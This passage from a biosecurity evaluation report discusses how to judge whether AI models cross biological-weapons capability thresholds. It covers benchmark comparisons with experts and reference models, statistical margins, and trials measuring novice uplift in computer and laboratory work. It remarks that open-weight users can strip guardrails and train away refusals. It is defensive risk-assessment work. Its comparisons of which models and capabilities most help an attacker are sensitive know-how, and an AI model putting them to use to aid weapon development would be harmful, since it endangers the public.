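Whether premise 3 holds depends a great deal on who the experts were. The WMDP biology baseline of 60.5% comes from two people, who had up to a week but no outside resources. All 18 models Shanghai AI Lab tested beat that baseline, including Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 73.5% and is small enough to run on a good home computer. BioLP-Bench's experts needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some hands-on experience. SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 before release in April 2026, one human expert did better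 than the model, but that person had answered only two questions.

The best reply is to use a harder comparison, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, in which virologists answered only questions in their own specialities. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. When a model beats every expert, it matters much less whether SecureBio chose the right average. For weaker models, the verdict depends on which expert they are compared with. Cai says that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, already matched the median virologist. Comparing models with the median expert instead of the best one would have led an outsider to flag them two years earlier.

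Someone could accept all this and still reject premise 4, because an amateur with an expert on the phone may lack materials, equipment or hands-on skill, and an attack needs many kinds of advice. Cai explains that SecureBio designs each test to measure one specific capability and combines several tests to cover one route to an attack. Beating virologists at troubleshooting shows only that a model can replace them for that job.

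On the other hand, the rule is aimed at something developers worry about. The Frontier Model Forum lists troubleshooting among the kinds of help in its account of the threshold, and Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons depends on a model taking a scarce specialist's place. Measuring how much the advice helps a novice requires experiments with people. Developers evidently don't regard outperforming experts as enough by itself, since Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level.

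### Rule three: the reference model

The last rule avoids asking how much ability is too much. If an undisclosed model scores as high as one whose developer put it over the threshold, outsiders presume that it is over the threshold too. This requires that:

5. The test ranks models in the same order as a full evaluation would.
6. The reference model really is over the threshold.

SecureBio's public dashboard is well suited to this. Because SecureBio tests every model with the same settings, score differences are less likely to come from prompting. The dashboard goes back more than three years and combines its biology results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind Epoch AI's index of general ability.

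Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) applies a similar comparison to a single model. DeepSeek commissioned the study, which appeared in November, three months after the model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed on its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no power to revise or veto the findings. It compared V4 Pro 0813 with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and best open-weight models in all five areas tested. This main finding ranks the model against others but does not determine whether it crosses a risk threshold.

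Different tests rank models differently, which is a problem for premise 5. In SecureBio's assessment, GPT-5.5 had the highest score yet on the Virology Capabilities Test, but its 53.2% on World Class Bio was lower than the scores of three earlier OpenAI models. The best of these, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 63.2% on the questions it agreed to answer. On the task-based ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 but set no record. These models all come from one company. Rankings could differ more between companies with different training data, particularly if one company trained its model on material that resembles a test.

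An outsider can reduce this problem by requiring a match on several tests. An average such as the Bio Capabilities Index is convenient, but it could let strength at recalling facts offset weakness at troubleshooting, even if the threat model depends on troubleshooting. Requiring a match on each relevant test is safer. Looking at the hard questions also helps, because two models that tie by answering every easy question may differ greatly on the rest. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult ones.

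For premise 6, some of the obvious reference models are poor choices. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was over its threshold, but had not confirmed that it was. The model's scores are also hard to use because it refused to answer more than half of SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and over 90% of its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It did very well on the questions it answered, but those may not be representative of the full tests.

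GPT-5.5 is a better choice because OpenAI classed it as High in biology and SecureBio tested it with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. It refused no questions on the virology and molecular biology tests and 0.1% of those on the pathogen test. An undisclosed model that matched its scores of 52.0%, 56.2% and 64.7% on those three tests would be a serious candidate for a High classification.

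OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 reached the High threshold, but a model that scores lower might have reached it too. To argue that a model is under the threshold, an outsider needs to compare it with a model whose developer judged it to be under. If the model being tested is open-weight, the outsider also has to allow for the further training that anyone can give it.

### The error bars a comparison needs

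SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs through the 322 questions. A margin that narrow can only reflect how much the score would change if the same model answered the same questions again.

A different set of 322 questions, equally good and on the same subject, would move the score much further. If p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is

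√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. For a score of 60% on 322 questions, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points and the margin is about 5 points either way. Further runs hardly reduce it, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time.

The narrow margin of error is the right one for testing whether a new version of a model does better on this particular list of questions. Judging a threshold requires the wide margin, because the judgment depends on how good the model is at virology troubleshooting in general.

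Comparing two models is a little more complicated. Suppose that one scores 52% and the other 47% on the virology test. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would be about 8 points, and a five-point lead would show very little. But they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so some of the chance variation cancels out. What matters is how often exactly one of them is right. Let b be the share of questions that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. The lead is b − c, and its standard error is

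√((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n)

If b is 7% and c is 2%, the five-point lead has a margin of about 3 points and is probably real. If b is 15% and c is 10%, the lead is the same but the margin is slightly over 5 points, so chance could explain it. The two models' overall percentages are identical in both cases, so an outsider needs to know which questions each model got right. Testers could release each model's marks by question number without revealing the questions.

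About 100 of the virology questions are text-only. For models that take only these, the margin of error at a score of 50% is about 10 points. For a fair comparison, the reference model's score must come from the same questions, and SecureBio reports scores on them separately.

Experts' scores also have margins of error, and the WMDP baseline's must be wide because it comes from two people. When a score's margin of error includes the threshold, evaluators should use the top of the range if they are worried about missing a dangerous model, and the bottom if they want to show that a model is dangerous.

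### DeepSeek-R1-0528 under all three rules

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an open-weight reasoning model, in May 2025 without a threshold determination. Shanghai AI Lab tested it the same way as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can serve as a below-threshold reference model. The margins in the table reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The ProtocolQA margins are based on 108 questions, the number that fits the lab's percentages, although Meta counted 82 in the version it used.

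| Test | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Human experts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 86.3% (± 2) | 60.5% | 87.1% (± 2) |
| ProtocolQA | 76.9% (± 8) | 79.0% | 73.2% (± 8) |
| BioLP-Bench | 20.9% (± 3) | 38.4% | 30.3% (± 3) |

The lab set no cut-off for biology other than the experts' scores, so we have to invent a cut-off to apply rule one. R1 is over the threshold if we set the cut-off at 80% on WMDP, but under it if we set the cut-off at 90%.

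Rule two leads to a different verdict on each benchmark. R1 scores far above the experts on WMDP and far below them on BioLP-Bench. On ProtocolQA it scores two points below them, which is well within the margin, so the result is inconclusive. The results on the two troubleshooting tests may differ because ProtocolQA lists possible corrections, while BioLP-Bench requires the model to find the mistake unaided. The unaided task is closer to what a novice with a failed experiment would need.

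Rule three gives no reason to presume that R1 is over the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was under it, and R1 is level with Claude on WMDP and ProtocolQA and about nine points behind on BioLP-Bench. If anything, these scores suggest that R1 was under the threshold too. However, the lab ran these tests without tools or further training, and R1's users can add both.

R1's WMDP score is weak evidence because a model as small as Qwen-2.5-7B also beats the experts. The BioLP-Bench result and the comparison with Claude are more informative. Both are evidence against R1 having crossed a threshold, but they don't rule it out. Shanghai AI Lab was similarly cautious about most of the models it tested, and its February 2026 update did not revisit biology or chemistry.

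The rules disagree in the same way about DeepSeek's newer model, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI found that it exceeds human baselines on selected biology tests and may lower knowledge barriers in laboratory troubleshooting, which is enough to flag it under rule two. Under rule three, the presumption does not apply if the reference model is GPT 5.6 Sol, because V4 Pro 0813 scores lower. But GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was already High in biology, so a model can score below the current leaders and still be over the threshold. Concordia AI also found that external guardrails made V4 Pro 0813 much more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the parameters can run the model without those guardrails.

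## Whether high scores mean real help to an attacker

Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices, meaning people with little or no laboratory experience. Both used AI models from mid-2025, the generation that had just outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The models helped a great deal in the trial where novices worked on a computer, but much less in the one where they worked in a laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which considers the two trials together, calls them "the most rigorous attempts yet" to base this kind of risk assessment on empirical evidence.

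### What an attacker has to do and what the tests cover

A biological attack generally has four stages. The attacker plans what to make, acquires materials and somewhere to work, produces the agent, and releases it. Most public tests concentrate on production. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) argue that key parts of this path are not strictly biological, and that existing tests often miss the links between parts. They built the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of open-ended prompts, to cover the whole path. Two tasks in ABC-Bench, SecureBio's set of task-based tests, concern ordering DNA, which is part of acquisition.

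| Stage | Public biology tests that touch it |
|---|---|
| Planning | WMDP, Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark |
| Acquisition | ABC-Bench (ordering DNA), Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark |
| Production | WMDP, Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios, BioLP-Bench, ABC-Bench (laboratory robot), Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark |
| Release | Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark |

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is a product:

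P(attack) = P(plan) × P(acquire) × P(produce) × P(release)

Each term is the chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones, and a troubleshooting score is evidence about only one term. A model that doubles the chance of production doubles the chance of the whole attack if everything else stays the same, but this increase makes no difference if the attacker has no way to get the materials.

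Both February trials studied novices, so they bear mainly on CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for amateurs making known weapons, and much less on CB-2.

### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports the computer trial, which Scale AI and SecureBio ran with two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The second group was 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program. Most of them did one longer task each, either with AI models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

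On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, roughly what blind guessing would give, and 27.7% when they could also use AI models. The virologists had averaged about 22%. If every question had five statements, the novices would have judged about 55% of statements correctly without the models and 77% with them.

Part of this gap exists because SecureBio had removed the questions that a web search could answer, so a group limited to the internet was bound to do badly. The comparison doesn't show how often an attacker would need the kind of knowledge the remaining questions test.

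The study's figure of 4.16 for the novices' advantage across all the tests is an odds ratio. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. They scored higher than the experts on SecureBio's pathogen test (41.3% against 31.0%) but lower on its molecular biology test (25.3% against 32.5%).

On one long virology design task, the models made no clear difference. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed the models' main advantage, finding the right information. This explanation would fit the other results, but a mistake in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task.

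A model working alone usually did better than a novice using one. o3 had scored 43.8% on the virology test when SecureBio published it, 16 points more than the novices scored with a choice of several models. Most of the novices tried to check the models' answers, but deferring to the models was associated with higher scores. So even on the same questions, with no laboratory work involved, a model's own benchmark score overstates how well a novice will do with its help.

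About 90% of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes a very different experience with later models. When Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, was writing a review of how benchmark scores connect to real-world risk, nearly every model he asked to check his facts refused. We can't infer much from either experience about open-weight models, since their users can train the refusals away.

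The main weakness of the trial is that only ten people answered the question sets, so one or two unusual participants could have moved the scores. Most earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, so they presumably tried less hard than an attacker would. But some had evaluated language models for a living or knew how to write good prompts, unlike most amateurs.

### Novices in the laboratory

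*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and half of them from the biological sciences. They resemble the people in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the safety classifiers switched off.

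In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a virus in cells. For safety, the trial used a virus that cannot copy itself unaided. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

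Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table below compares the laboratory results, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with those of the computer trial. Both trials used models from the same generation.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
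| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments on a computer (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Laboratory: pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Laboratory: cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Laboratory: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Laboratory: producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Laboratory: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group passed, a statistically significant difference. The difference was just short of significant when all participants were included.

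Models also helped people get further before failing. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the last one in DNA assembly was completed by a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group. With more than eight weeks, some people in the model group who failed might have finished.

The trial was too small for a task that so few people could finish. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect or more than doubled success. A fivefold gain, which Anthropic once described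 as significant additional risk, looks unlikely, although Anthropic was scoring written plans for acquiring a weapon, not laboratory work.

An average can also hide how much models help the ablest novices, who matter most because an attack needs only one of them. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting the virus, so completing the core tasks meant producing the virus and assembling the DNA. If success at these two tasks were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have managed both. The actual rates were roughly two to three times higher, which suggests that success was concentrated in a few able people. But there were only nine successes in total, far too few to show how much models help such people.

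The result surprised most of the 77 people in a forecasting survey. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast of 12% completion without models and 27% with them. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

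Parry and colleagues also asked what the trial implied for real-world risk. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. These estimates are only opinions, but they are among the few attempts to quantify how uplift affects risk.

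### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

One explanation for the gap between the trials is that novices lack practical skill, which a chatbot can't give them. The participants' reports fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who had models came to think less of them over the eight weeks. People also used the models unevenly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although many virology questions depend on evidence like a picture of failing cells. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones.

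A later review of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks points to the models themselves. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes this review, which SecureBio and the research organisation RAND carried out. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task on which the model group did worse. Before any practical work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a computational problem that a good model should be able to solve.

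In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. Their success rate was 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted. The 29 may also have been better than the rest at practical work, so 41% is probably an overestimate for the whole group.

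Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their scores on multiple-choice cloning questions, yet the models often failed at the cloning problem the participants faced. So the inference from score to uplift first broke down at the step from score to capability, before any lab work began.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, but it is hard to tell from stand-in scores how much larger. The virology score rose from 43.8% for o3 to 52.0% for GPT-5.5, which does not show whether a model now picks the right DNA. Success on this one problem also would not show that a model can plan the whole procedure, since *BenchBench-Cloning* found that leading models still struggle to produce complete cloning plans.

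### Whether laboratory skill is a real barrier

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as the feel of a delicate procedure or a sense of when cells look unhealthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that assessments of AI risk have neglected it. On this view, laboratory skill comes from working beside someone who has it, and a model trained on text can't pass on muscle memory. Sceptics can add that an attacker needs equipment, supplies and somewhere to work unnoticed, none of which a model provides.

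SecureBio replied in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Running a protocol in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a protocol or diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers poor protection.

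Jia and colleagues' evidence that people learn the basics easily consists mostly of counts of students. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. Most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory. The paper also mentions amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home. Their situation is closer to that of the attackers of concern, but growing modified bacteria falls far short of making a weapon.

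The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it to a demanding standard. That counts against tacit knowledge as a general barrier. But only about one in eight of that group produced the virus, which Active Site notes is considered easier to make than influenza. The trial can't show how much infrastructure matters, because everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory and nobody had to buy or set up anything.

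If Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest route, an attacker has less need of the expert troubleshooting that the virology test measures. The danger would then be greater than sceptics suppose, but less of it would come from AI. If the sceptics are right, the advice is valuable but a novice can't act on it. A high troubleshooting score matters most for people who can do the basic work but get stuck when it goes wrong. Jia and colleagues left how AI changes these barriers to a later article.

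### A model that programs a laboratory robot

Robots can do some of the lab work that requires steady hands. One task in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write a program that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method, using the right volumes and temperatures. Software checks the result in simulation and gives partial credit for each requirement the program meets.

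All eight models that Liu and colleagues tested outscored the human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores, while the experts averaged 20%. That comparison overstates the models' advantage. Only nine experts did this task, all of them biologists, and some of their errors were in the programming. The DNA design tasks also required them to write code, where a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool.

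The results for open-weight models are more useful for judging undisclosed models. Kimi K2.5 scored 73% on the robot task, the same as GPT-5.4, and Qwen3.5 scored 57%. Both also beat the experts' average on the two DNA design tasks, with few refusals. Models in general did worst on the task about screening DNA orders, for which they could find no published method, and three leading closed models refused it entirely.

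Liu and colleagues then tried the task on a physical robot. They gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and live photographs of the robot's deck. A human assistant told the model where the materials were and ran the programs it wrote. When a program failed to start, the assistant passed the error message back and the model corrected the program. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. The success rate was higher than in simulation, perhaps because the assistant kept going until each program ran, while in simulation the model often didn't check its own work thoroughly.

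This is better evidence than any question set that a model can use its knowledge to produce a physical result. But the case was favourable, because the method was well documented and the kit's maker supplied harmless test DNA. The assistant had a robot, and someone still had to put the DNA into cells. In the Active Site trial, 78% of novices without AI models passed the pipetting task, so handling liquids was hardly their main difficulty. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that the findings do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

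### Help for experts

An expert might get more out of the same model than a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may follow bad advice for weeks. But experts also have less to learn, which limits what they can gain on familiar work. A trial with novices can't show which of these effects is stronger.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, relays Anthropic's account of five worrying cases of biological research with Claude, all involving scientists. These users did not need help with basic lab techniques such as pipetting. Five cases do not show how common such use is, but they give some reason to look more closely at experts.

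How much a model could help with novel weapons depends partly on whether it can operate the specialised software that biologists use to predict and design proteins. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models at RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool suits a given purpose. All of them did worse when the same kind of question was set in a realistic research scenario, even those that refused almost nothing. Most could not consistently run the two tools they were given. Giving a model more biological detail did not reliably improve its work, so even an expert might struggle to predict what kind of information would help.

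The drop in scores from plain questions to scenarios suggests that knowledge tests such as WMDP, whose questions also lack the context of a project, may overstate practical ability. A model can name the right tool when asked about it and still fail to select it for a problem that requires it.

In a METR article (2026), a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. These will be harder to run than the novice trial because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

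### Using a trial to judge a model it did not include

Laboratory trials can't keep up with model releases. METR counted four launches of leading models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR doesn't think money is the main obstacle, since it estimates that two benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, cost $2.9 million and $0.4 million. The larger obstacle is that too few people can run such a trial.

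METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers would still apply to each new model between trials. In effect, a trial would show how much uplift goes with a given score. An outsider can already do something like this with the Active Site results. In mid-2025, when o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test, novices who could use it along with its main rivals gained only modestly in laboratory work. If an undisclosed model has a similar score and is no better at the design problems those models failed to solve, the trial is a reason to expect modest help from it too. The trial sets no upper limit on the help a model could give if it scores well above that level.

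METR accepts that the proposal works only where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release. For open-weight models, the evidence of uplift would have to come before release.

### A test built from the threat model

Ackerman and colleagues, at the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, started with what an attacker would need to do, whereas most test designers start with a branch of biology and ask what a model knows about it. They divided the path to a bacterial attack into categories, then into tasks, and then into the questions an attacker would need to ask about each task. From these they developed 1,010 prompts, aiming for ones that ordinary search tools cannot answer. The prompts allow for attackers of differing ability.

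Because the benchmark has no answer key, experts read the model's answers and rate them for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public. They also estimate how likely a typical user would be to accept each answer instead of looking elsewhere. A multiple-choice test can't provide this last rating, which is useful since novices in the Active Site trial often accepted wrong answers.

Some prompts name pathogens that governments have long associated with weapons. Many other tests use harmless substitutes for safety reasons. Ackerman and colleagues argue that these substitutes can mislead, because a model's training data may include less about laboratory work with a dangerous organism and more about its history as a weapon. The same concern applies to the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out the most hazardous material.

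In a pilot, the team gave the prompts to one open model and kept 942 answers after removing refusals and obvious nonsense. The 15 raters included microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who study the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each rated about 200 to 400 answers, or roughly three to six ratings per answer. It would be hard to repeat this much expert work for every model release.

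The ratings are also judgements about text. A microbiologist can say that an answer is accurate and complete, but nobody attempted the work with it, so the benchmark only estimates uplift. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name because the model refused so little that publicising its performance could have helped someone choose it. That is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't use it as a reference model.

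### Chemistry

All these trials and tests concern biology. Active Site says its method could extend to other practical skills, including chemical synthesis, but someone judging an undisclosed model's ability in chemistry can't assume the biology results carry over. Among the three core laboratory tasks, the novices did best at keeping cells alive and much worse at assembling DNA, and neither task has a close counterpart in making a toxic chemical. The barriers also differ, since a chemist has to control a reaction and handle a substance that may injure them.

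WMDP's chemistry questions cover more of the steps in an attack than its biology questions, because some concern obtaining materials and deployment. But they are multiple-choice questions about knowledge, which proved the least reliable kind of evidence in biology. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, so an outsider who relies only on virology scores could miss a model whose main danger is in chemistry.

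## What a score near the ceiling still shows

By early 2025 the leading AI models were getting most of WMDP's biology questions right, so another high score added little information. Such a test is saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the models of interest. People also call a test saturated when models have overtaken human experts on it, even if the models still get half the questions wrong.

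In its documentation for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The highest score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which would be close to the maximum only if about half the questions were faulty. They found that implausible because SecureBio had reviewed the questions at length. The top score has since risen to about 61%, so the test was not saturated at the time.

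If models beat every expert but their scores can still rise, an outsider can no longer learn much from the expert baseline but can still compare an undisclosed model with a reference model. If scores are near the maximum, that comparison fails too, because two models that both score 87% may differ greatly in abilities the test doesn't measure.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. This definition doesn't mention humans. If the scores bunch together well below the apparent maximum, they call it stagnation, since a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

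### How the scores rose

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times. Over that period, the best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on CloningScenarios and on WMDP's biology questions.

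WMDP scores then levelled off well below 100%. Justen takes this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the test, such as wrong answers in the key. If so, the real maximum may be around 90%, and a model that scores 87% could gain only about three more points. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) puts the leading models at 80–90% in February 2025, about a year after the test came out.

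Scores on WMDP's other two parts had more room to rise. The top score on the computer security questions rose from 68.9% to 88.0% in the year before Concordia AI's first report, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. On the chemistry questions, Meta's four open-weight models scored from 64.6% to 76.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Meta's results also show what a saturated test can hide. It gave the same four models WMDP's biology questions and four harder tests:

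| Test | Human experts | Meta's CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 60.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 31.2% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 48.1% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 22.0% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 40.7% |
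| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 25.0% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b is ahead on everything else. It leads by nine points on BioLP-Bench, where each score has a margin of error of about three points. An outsider with only the WMDP results would have treated the two models as equals and missed the difference in troubleshooting, which is closer to the help that developers worry about.

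On the full virology test, o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% a year later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at about 61%. That is roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and about level with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to pass by exploiting patterns in the answers. The expert baseline is still about 22%.

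Scores from the developers' own reports are harder to place in this history. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that OpenAI's report on o3 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early version of the virology test with slightly different questions.

The scoring rule exaggerates how far a score of 61% is from the maximum. With five statements per question, GPT-6.2 Astra's score corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly, compared with 85% for o3. The rule also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong about one statement in fifty (an invented figure), a flawless virologist would score only 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

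### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous. Li and colleagues made the same point about WMDP. Ho and Berg suggest that this ambiguity is partly why Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution.

Some invented figures show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% belief that an undisclosed model is over a capability threshold. The outsider then gives it a test with a pass mark that 95% of models over the threshold reach, along with 80% of models under it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is over the threshold becomes

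after a pass: (0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 34%

after a fail: (0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 10%

A pass barely changes the outsider's mind because most safe models pass too. A fail cuts the estimate by two-thirds.

This test is still worth running, because about 15% of models would fail it and the outsider could worry less about those. If models improved until 99% of those under the threshold passed, and 99.9% of those over it, a fail would be even more reassuring than before, but fewer than one model in a hundred would fail. A pass would only move the estimate from 30% to 30.2%. Saturation therefore removes most of the reassuring evidence by making fails rare.

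Scores on WMDP's biology questions are close to the ceiling for any model that outsiders are likely to worry about. Raising the pass mark doesn't help much, because the difference between 86% and 89% may be due to chance or to which models happen to match errors in the answer key.

An outsider can learn something from either result on a harder test. If 90% of models over the threshold pass and only 40% of those under it do, again with invented figures, a pass raises the estimated chance that a model is over the threshold from 30% to 49%, and a fail lowers it to 7%. The Virology Capabilities Test was in roughly this position in 2025. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on it lent "special credibility" to the idea that models could help amateurs, because it is difficult and asks about practical know-how, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test.

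However, the reassurance from a fail depends on the assumption that a dangerous model would need the ability being tested. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only basic laboratory skills, which casts doubt on this assumption. If only 60% of models over the threshold would pass the harder test, instead of 90%, a fail would lower the estimate from 30% to 22%.

### What a high WMDP score can still rule out

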